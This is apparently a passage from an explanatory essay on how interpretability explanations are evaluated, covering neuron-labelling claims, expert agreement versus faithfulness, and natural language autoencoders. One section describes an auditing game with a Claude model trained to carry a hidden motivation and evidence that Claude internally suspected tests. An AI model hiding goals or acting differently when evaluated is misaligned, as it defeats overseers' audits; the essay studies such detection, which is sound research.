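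But the definition of success also changed. The 2023 project scored labels by how well they predicted activations, so the share of readable neurons depended on the cutoff score. The 2026 estimate counts neurons that people and tools classify as having one main function. A neuron can meet this standard even if no short label predicts its activations well. Better tools and the looser standard probably each account for some of the rise from 1.7% to 70%, but these figures don't show how much each contributed. thezvi also says that the jump from 1.7% to 90% isn't like-for-like.

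#### What counts as one job

thezvi quotes an example from the essay that shows how much the definition matters. One neuron responded to the letters "iy", then came to respond to "diy" and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Cammarata calls this recursive generalization, and compares it to a branch growing smaller branches. Someone who counts distinct triggers could say that the neuron has three meanings. He proposes to treat a neuron with two or three such meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, because the network itself treats them as similar.

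Suppose that, of 100 neurons, 40 respond to exactly one thing, 50 respond to one main thing and to others related to it, and 10 respond to unrelated things. One researcher could truthfully report that 40% have a single meaning and another that 90% do, even though they agree on how every neuron behaves.

The unit being judged also matters. A neuron's output can usually be positive or negative, and a "pole" is apparently one of these two directions. If so, a neuron that stood for one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative would count as two poles with one concept each, but as one polysemantic neuron if the unit were the whole neuron.

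Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. IBTimes UK reports that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to Hindustan Times, he also worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron whose main function is harmless might do something harmful in combination with others. On this view, even a correct figure of 90% would not show how much of the model's behaviour researchers had explained.

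Cammarata's best examples don't depend on a loose definition, though. Researchers had treated one neuron in an image model as a standard example of a neuron that responds to unrelated concepts, because it responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He concluded that it detects V shapes. IBTimes UK reports that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. The new description could therefore have failed when tested on other images. In another case quoted by thezvi, a language-model neuron responded to "pr", some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When decoded or translated, the addresses and the Bengali also turned out to be "pr" words.

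Those examples show that some neurons have a hidden common theme, but not how many do. People are good at finding a theme in any list, especially if they expect one. Researchers could measure this tendency by combining passages that activate two unrelated neurons into one fake neuron, then mixing many such fakes in with the real ones. If judges found one main job in 60% of the fakes, the 90% figure for real neurons would be much less impressive. If they found one in only 5%, the objection about loose definitions would be much weaker.

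### What a published rate can leave out

The two cases differ in how much outsiders can reconstruct, but the same kinds of information matter in both.

Readers need to know what an agreement figure is a percentage of. "Above 80%" is a percentage of checklist items, most of which the raters passed, and "90%" is a percentage of neuron poles. A casual reader could mistake the first for the share of research projects that MechEvalAgent judged correctly throughout, and the second for the share of a model's behaviour that its neurons' main jobs explain.

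Excluding cases can raise the agreement rate without any change in the tool. Suppose a tool agrees with experts on 70 of 100 cases. If its builders remove 12 of the 30 disagreements as "ambiguous", the rate becomes 70 out of 88, or about 80%. Some cases really are ambiguous, but builders who look for ambiguity only among the disagreements will leave in the ambiguous cases on which the tool happened to agree with the experts.

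Agreement figures can also be too high because builders normally try several prompts, models and thresholds, then report the version that worked best. Suppose ten versions of a tool all have a true agreement rate of 75%, and the builders test each on a fresh set of 30 cases. There is a 64% chance that at least one version will agree with the experts on 26 or more cases (87%). A paper that describes only that version will overstate how good it is, even if every number is correct. Testing all ten on the same cases reduces the variation between their scores, but the builders may then adapt the tool to the quirks of those cases. They can avoid both problems by testing the final version once on new cases.

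Bai and colleagues mention early versions of MechEvalAgent and the stricter prompts they added, but they don't say how many versions they tried or whether they developed them on the same 30 projects. If they changed the prompts after comparing the agent's answers with the raters', the reported agreement rate would be higher than the rate on new projects. This problem would be much smaller if they finished the prompts before any human rating.

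Readers also need to know what the judges had seen. In the fetal ultrasound study, clinicians' agreement with the model doubled once they knew its estimate. MechEvalAgent's agreement rates come from raters who assessed the projects independently, while its quality scores come from people who had its reasons in front of them, so the agreement rates are better evidence of accuracy. Reading a neuron's label before looking at the examples has a similar influence, because the reader then knows which theme to look for.

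### Replication and preregistration

To preregister a study, researchers publish their plan before they collect the data. For MechEvalAgent, a plan could have specified the projects, the rule for combining three runs, the treatment of "not applicable" and a comparison with "always PASS". It could also have named who would check the failures that only the agent found, and set how many had to be real for the team to claim success. Readers would then know that the team had not chosen these rules after seeing which ones gave the best result. The team could still report unplanned findings, such as the problem with the redundancy item, as long as it labelled them as unplanned.

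An independent study is needed to provide neutral raters and measure how often experts agree; preregistration would have done neither. Since the code for MechEvalAgent is public, another group could run it on projects it had chosen, with at least two outside experts reviewing each. Experts who didn't know whether a person or the agent had raised an issue could then decide whether it was real. If they judged most of the agent's extra issues to be real, there would be good reason to count its disagreement with the original raters in its favour.

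A repeat study of Cammarata's claim that used the same definition might find 90% again without answering Nanda's objection. The two sides would first have to agree on a test. Judges could use one set of texts to describe a random sample of neurons, then use those descriptions to predict how strongly each neuron activates on new texts, including texts that produce only weak activations. The two sides would also need to agree beforehand on how accurate the predictions must be, because a low enough passing mark would bring back the original dispute.

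## Can experts agree with an explanation that is false of the model?

A domain expert can agree with an explanation that is false of the model, or reject one that is true of it, because she judges explanations by what she knows about the task. Preregistration and outside raters make an agreement rate more trustworthy, but they don't change what it measures.

### Four cases

Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. Technicians at the site that treats most of the pneumonia patients put a small metal marker in the corner of every image they take. The model could learn to use signs of disease in the lungs, or it could learn to use the marker as a shortcut. Its predictions would be similar either way, as long as the images come from the same sites. A radiologist then sees a heatmap for a correct pneumonia prediction.

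| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses the lungs | The heatmap covers the diseased area, and the radiologist agrees | The heatmap covers something else, such as a shoulder, and the radiologist disagrees |
| The model uses the marker | The heatmap covers the marker, and the radiologist disagrees | The heatmap covers the diseased area, and the radiologist agrees |

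The radiologist agrees when the model and the method both work. She also agrees when the model relies on the marker and the heatmap wrongly points to the lungs, which gives her false confidence in a model that will fail at any hospital without markers. If the heatmap correctly shows the marker, she disagrees and the method scores lower, even though it has exposed the model's fault.

Wang and Wang (2022) published a similar table in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*. They left the last case uncertain because an unfaithful heatmap might highlight something that matters to neither the model nor the radiologist. The case above it is also uncertain, because the heatmap could cover a part of the lung that the model ignored but the radiologist accepts as a sign of disease.

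Wang and Wang also showed how a faithful explanation can fail the pointing game, using a model simple enough to read. The model classified handwritten digits by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding up the products, so the list of products is a faithful explanation of each score. At first, the pixel with the largest product was always inside the box around the digit, so the explanation scored 100% in the pointing game. They then changed the weights for the top-left pixel so that it contributed more than any other pixel to the score for every digit. This raised all the scores equally, so the model's answers stayed the same, but the pointing-game result fell to 0%.

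The pointing game counted all of the products as misses, although they correctly described how the model calculated each score. This is true even if a good explanation of the model's choice between digits would leave out a pixel that adds the same amount to every score, since such a pixel doesn't help the model choose.

### How much an expert's approval should count

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an expert's approval supports an explanation:

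likelihood ratio = share of faithful explanations that experts accept / share of unfaithful explanations that experts accept

Suppose experts accept 85% of faithful explanations and 70% of unfaithful ones. Someone who gave an explanation a 50% chance of being faithful should raise that to only 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.70), or about 55%, after an expert accepts it. A rejection would be more informative, lowering the chance from 50% to 33%, because experts reject 15% of faithful explanations and 30% of unfaithful ones.

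Those rates are invented, but the X-ray example shows how they could arise. Suppose radiologists accept 95% of heatmaps that cover the diseased area and 5% of all others. They would accept 85% of faithful heatmaps if the model used the diseased area for 89% of its predictions, and 70% of unfaithful heatmaps if 72% of them covered the diseased area.

If the model used the diseased area for only 30% of its predictions, radiologists would accept 32% of the faithful heatmaps. If they still accepted 70% of the unfaithful ones, the ratio of the two rates would be 0.46, and an expert's approval would lower the chance that a heatmap is faithful from 50% to 31%. Approval therefore supports a method only if the model often uses the same reasons as an expert, which is usually part of what the researcher is trying to find out.

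Experts may accept an unfaithful explanation because, if it seems plausible, they have no reason to keep looking. *Sensible AI* (2022) applies research on how people make sense of situations, and suggests that a radiologist with a plausible saliency map might not try to interpret it accurately, even if the model relies on a spurious correlation. The problem may be worse when language models explain their own answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, describes these explanations as highly plausible but questionably faithful.

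Asking more experts doesn't solve this. If ten radiologists accepted the same heatmap and each approval were separate evidence, the combined likelihood ratio would be about 7, enough to raise a 50% chance to 87%. But all ten probably accept it for the same reason, which is that it covers the diseased area.

Researchers can raise the ratio by choosing cases where the possible reasons lead to different heatmaps. For example, they could use X-rays of healthy lungs that include a marker and that the model misclassifies as pneumonia. A heatmap over healthy lung tissue would look odd, so radiologists would probably accept fewer unfaithful heatmaps. Researchers could also show the radiologists how covering the marker changes the prediction. If the radiologists then accepted 80% of faithful explanations and 10% of unfaithful ones, the ratio would be 8, and one approval would raise the probability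 that an explanation is faithful from 50% to 89%.

### Patterns that changed with the dataset

Interpretability researchers can make the same kind of mistake as radiologists. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's final layer. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Its top examples from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, while those from novels described characters pulling out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher with only one of these datasets could have written a clear label that failed on the other two.

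The team checked how common this was by having two annotators look for a pattern in each set of ten sentences. Some sets contained the sentences that most activated a neuron, some contained the sentences that scored highest along a random direction (a random weighted combination of the neurons), and the rest contained random sentences. The annotators didn't know whether a set was random or top-scoring.

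| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 25 | 80% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

A pattern is therefore good evidence that someone didn't pick the sentences at random, with a likelihood ratio of 80 / 14, or almost 6. But it is no evidence that a neuron is more meaningful than a random direction, because the likelihood ratio there is 80 / 82, or about 1. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by the fact that similar sentences produce similar activity in BERT, so the highest-scoring sentences in almost any direction tend to share a subject. Each dataset also produces its own range of activity, so the shared subject changes with the dataset.

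The team found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets, but this is a rough figure. The table of results includes only five neuron sets from Quora, so the annotators can't have checked more than five neurons on all four datasets.

Some directions did have a consistent meaning. In any one dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs had a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9% had a steady trend in all four datasets, but that is far more than chance would produce. Unlike asking more people to read the same ten sentences, testing a label on several datasets can therefore separate some real patterns from illusory ones.

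### Natural language autoencoders

A newer method produces explanations in ordinary English. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a system that adds two copies of the language model under study, a verbalizer that turns internal activity into text and a reconstructor that tries to recover the activity from that text. Training rewards the verbalizer for text that leads to an accurate reconstruction, which the developers measure as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

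FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activity)

An FVE of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means no better than guessing the mean. The versions for three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activity. They imagine an explanation with two claims, that the activity occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor might need only the list of words, so the claim about softening bad news could be false without lowering the score. A human reader would probably find that claim sensible and miss the mistake too. The text reads well because the developers first train the verbalizer on summaries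 written by Claude, then penalise it for straying far from that style.

Anthropic has evidence besides the reconstruction score. In one experiment, the text indicated that Claude planned to end a rhyming couplet with "rabbit". Researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, reconstructed the activity from both versions and used the difference to alter Claude's activity. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

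Anthropic also ran an auditing game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to have a hidden motivation. An auditor with the new method identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, without access to the training data that had caused it. Auditors with only other interpretability tools succeeded less than 3% of the time. Success shows only that the text contained a useful clue, not that most of its statements were true.

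The evidence is harder to interpret when the text describes what a model believes. The explanations indicated that Claude suspected a test on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of the ordinary conversations examined. The measure changed as expected when researchers made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use. But they point out that the results would be the same if that state responded only to artificial prompts or benchmark formatting and the verbalizer wrongly described it as suspicion.

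Researchers also removed individual claims from the explanations and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims worsened it more than removing false ones, which suggests that the score partly reflects accuracy. But all the claims they tested were about the input text, not the model's reasoning. Removing false claims related to the text also worsened the reconstruction more than removing unrelated ones, so a claim seems to improve the score by being close to the subject, even when it is wrong. The trends were noisy, and the rate of invented details didn't fall during training.

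Anthropic acknowledges that the explanations can be wrong. One referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. Mistakes like this are easy to check, but mistakes about the model's reasoning are not. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes instead of relying on single claims, and tries to confirm findings with other methods. Šekrst and Geld reply that confirmation is hardest in the cases that matter most, such as when a deployed model may have hidden aims.

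The criticism of the reconstruction score is convincing, but it relies on constructed examples and doesn't show how often real explanations misdescribe a model's reasoning. Anthropic's best evidence comes from changing the model's activity and from finding a motivation that developers had planted, and neither result depends on readers finding the explanations sensible.

### Tuning explanations to please people

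In a review of explanation methods published between 2014 and 2020, 68 of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation measured plausibility, the most common of the 12 criteria. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, cite this figure and argue that researchers shouldn't use plausibility to evaluate or optimise methods for real users.

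They worry most about plausible explanations for wrong predictions, which they call misleading explanations. Even reasonably faithful methods can produce these, because several explanations of one prediction may be about equally faithful. A developer who tunes a method to favour the most plausible one will favour it for wrong predictions as well as right ones.

Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a developer tunes its explanations to please raters.

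| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions with a plausible explanation | 72 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
| Wrong predictions with a plausible explanation | 8 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Overall plausibility | 80% | 96% |
| Chance that a plausibly explained prediction is correct | 90% | 81% |

Before tuning, odd explanations would have warned users about 12 of the 20 mistakes, but afterwards they would warn them about only two. The method would look much better in a paper, but a user who trusted the plausible explanations would do little better than one who trusted every prediction. Comparing ten methods and choosing the one with the highest plausibility score can have the same effect as tuning, even if nobody intends it.

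Jin, Li and Hamarneh also cite an experiment in which explanations that concealed a bail model's unfairness led 47 law students to trust it more. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, because people want to understand a decision but a system optimised for plausibility is designed to persuade them that the decision is right.

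Jin, Li and Hamarneh do see a role for plausibility as an intermediate measure. They suggest optimising how closely plausibility tracks something useful, such as whether the prediction is correct. By that standard, the method in the example was better before tuning.

### What people's judgement adds

A faithful explanation is useless if nobody can understand it. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that plausibility is a prerequisite for understanding. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, holds that explanations are easier to interpret when they match human expectations.

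The X-ray example shows a limit to this argument. A radiologist can understand that a model relies on a marker, even if she would not have expected it and thinks it is a poor way to diagnose pneumonia. Evaluators therefore need to assess understanding and agreement separately.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured understanding by how well people could predict a model's answers. They studied six saliency methods with 1,150 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants first saw images with the model's predictions, and most also saw heatmaps. They then predicted the model's answers on new images without heatmaps. Some participants were trained with control heatmaps, which highlighted eye-catching areas and didn't depend on the model.

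In one task, a model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. After the last training session, participants who had seen Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted its answers correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those who had seen no heatmaps and 61.4% for those who had seen the control. Some methods also helped people predict how a model classified leaves, but none helped them predict the answers of a model that often confused two species of fox.

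The team then compared usefulness with a standard measure of faithfulness that, like ERASER's, removes the parts of the input ranked most important. Methods that did better on this measure were no more useful, and may have been slightly less so. One possible reason the heatmaps didn't help with foxes is that they show which parts of an image the model used but not what it detected there. A heatmap that highlights the ears, for example, doesn't show whether the model was responding to a pointed shape or a round one.

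These results show that a good score on an automatic test doesn't guarantee that people will learn anything about the model. They don't show that faithfulness is unimportant, because the comparison covered only six methods and removing pixels is a disputed way to measure faithfulness. Sun treats plausibility, usefulness and faithfulness as complementary for similar reasons.

Expert agreement can also help evaluate the model once other tests have shown that an explanation is faithful. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, reports the argument that checking whether an explanation looks reasonable evaluates the model instead of the explanation. If a heatmap is known to be faithful, a radiologist's objection to it suggests a problem with the model.

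Agreement with experts is stronger evidence when the experts have experimented on the model themselves. For example, the published description of the indirect-object circuit is based on interventions on the model. If a system independently produces a matching description, those interventions give the new description some support too. That support is much weaker if the system has memorised the published description.

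### Changing the model or its input

The most direct way to test an explanation is to intervene, by changing something that supposedly matters and checking whether the output changes as expected. For the X-ray model, a researcher could cover the marker. If the predicted chance of pneumonia fell from 90% to 20%, this would support the heatmap that highlighted the marker and count against the one that highlighted the lungs.

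But covering the marker also creates an image unlike any in the training data, and the model may react to the patch itself. Wang and Wang give an example of how such tests can mislead. They masked pixels in photographs and measured how quickly an image classifier's accuracy fell. Accuracy fell faster when they masked pixels in random order than when they masked the pixels Grad-CAM ranked highest, so by this test a random ranking explained the model better than Grad-CAM did. A researcher can guard against this by also covering an equally large area elsewhere, or by replacing the marker with one from another site.

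Researchers can also intervene on a model's internal activity. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the feature had nothing to do with the state, this swap would be unlikely to produce California's capital.

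The method took a lot of human work for each prompt. The features also came from a second model that researchers had trained to imitate Claude, so they might not match Claude's own components. But the changed answer came from Claude itself, which makes this less of a problem.

An intervention can also show that some activity affects a model's answers without showing what that activity represents. In another of Anthropic's tests, researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation "even numbers are rewarded" and used the difference between the two versions to alter the model's activity, which changed its answers. Šekrst and Geld note that the activity could represent a belief about rewards, the task's instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, and that the intervention would have the same effect in all three cases.

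They suggest an easy way to find out which claims in an explanation have any support. A researcher edits one claim about what the activity does and checks whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score doesn't support that claim. If it does, the researcher can use the difference between the two reconstructions to alter the model's activity and check whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

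### Predicting new outputs

An explanation should also help someone predict what the model will do on new inputs. Colin and colleagues tested this with the heatmaps hidden, because a heatmap could reveal the answer without helping anyone understand the model. They also made sure the model was wrong on half of the dog and fox images, so that participants couldn't succeed just by recognising the animals.

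A false explanation can still pass if the test uses the wrong inputs. Suppose the X-ray model relies entirely on the marker, and the marker correctly indicates whether a patient has pneumonia in 95 of 100 new images. Someone who believes the model detects diseased lungs, and who can recognise pneumonia perfectly, will correctly predict 95 of the model's 100 answers. On images where the marker and the disease don't match, the same person would get every prediction wrong. A low score doesn't prove an explanation false either, since it may be true but too hard for participants to use.

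A formula can make the predictions instead of a person. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) does this for methods that explain an image classifier through concepts such as object parts. Each explanation lists concepts and their importance. The paper's measure, SURF, multiplies the strength of each concept in the image by its importance, adds up the results for each possible answer and compares these scores with the model's own. One of SURF's two error measures is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible.

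They tested seven methods on a classifier of everyday objects.

| Method | Same top answer as the model | Error in probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| C-SHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 |

ICE's explanations almost always led to the right answer but implied very different probabilities from the model's. For example, if the model gave "tractor" a probability of 0.98 and the explanation implied 0.36, "tractor" might still be the top answer for both, but the error would be 0.62. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful, including several that had scored highly on earlier measures.

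They also tested the measures by taking the classifier's real weights as a perfect explanation and then replacing parts of it with random numbers. ICE's measure still gave a perfect score when the importance of every concept was random, because it does not take importance into account. SURF's error rose from 0 to 0.862.

SURF works only on the final layer, where the model's calculation really is a weighted sum, so a good score doesn't show how earlier layers detected the concepts. Each explanation in the main comparison also used only five concepts per answer, and keeping it that short loses some accuracy. Kumar and Ahuja show that the methods can be unfaithful and describe many of the unfaithful ones as visually compelling. But they didn't ask people to rate them, so their results don't show how often experts would have accepted the explanations anyway.

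### Planting the mechanism

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by building a model whose mechanism they already know. Wang and Wang did this by changing the weight of one pixel, and Anthropic did it on a larger scale by training a hidden motivation into Claude Haiku 3.5.

But training doesn't guarantee that a model learns only what its developers intended. A model trained on X-rays with a marker might use both the marker and the lungs, so researchers still need interventions to check that the planted shortcut is the one it uses. Planted mechanisms may also be simpler or easier to find than the ones models learn on their own. On AgenticInterpBench, the agent that did best at describing circuits with known roles did worst on a circuit from an ordinary language model.

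Planting mechanisms also lets researchers measure the likelihood ratio. Researchers could train some X-ray models to rely on a marker and others to rely on the lungs, confirm this with interventions, and collect heatmaps from several methods. Radiologists would judge the heatmaps without knowing which model each came from. If they accepted 85 of 100 faithful heatmaps and 70 of 100 unfaithful ones, the ratio would be about 1.2, and approval would be weak evidence of faithfulness for those methods and models. The ratio might be different for a model with a shortcut that nobody had thought to plant.
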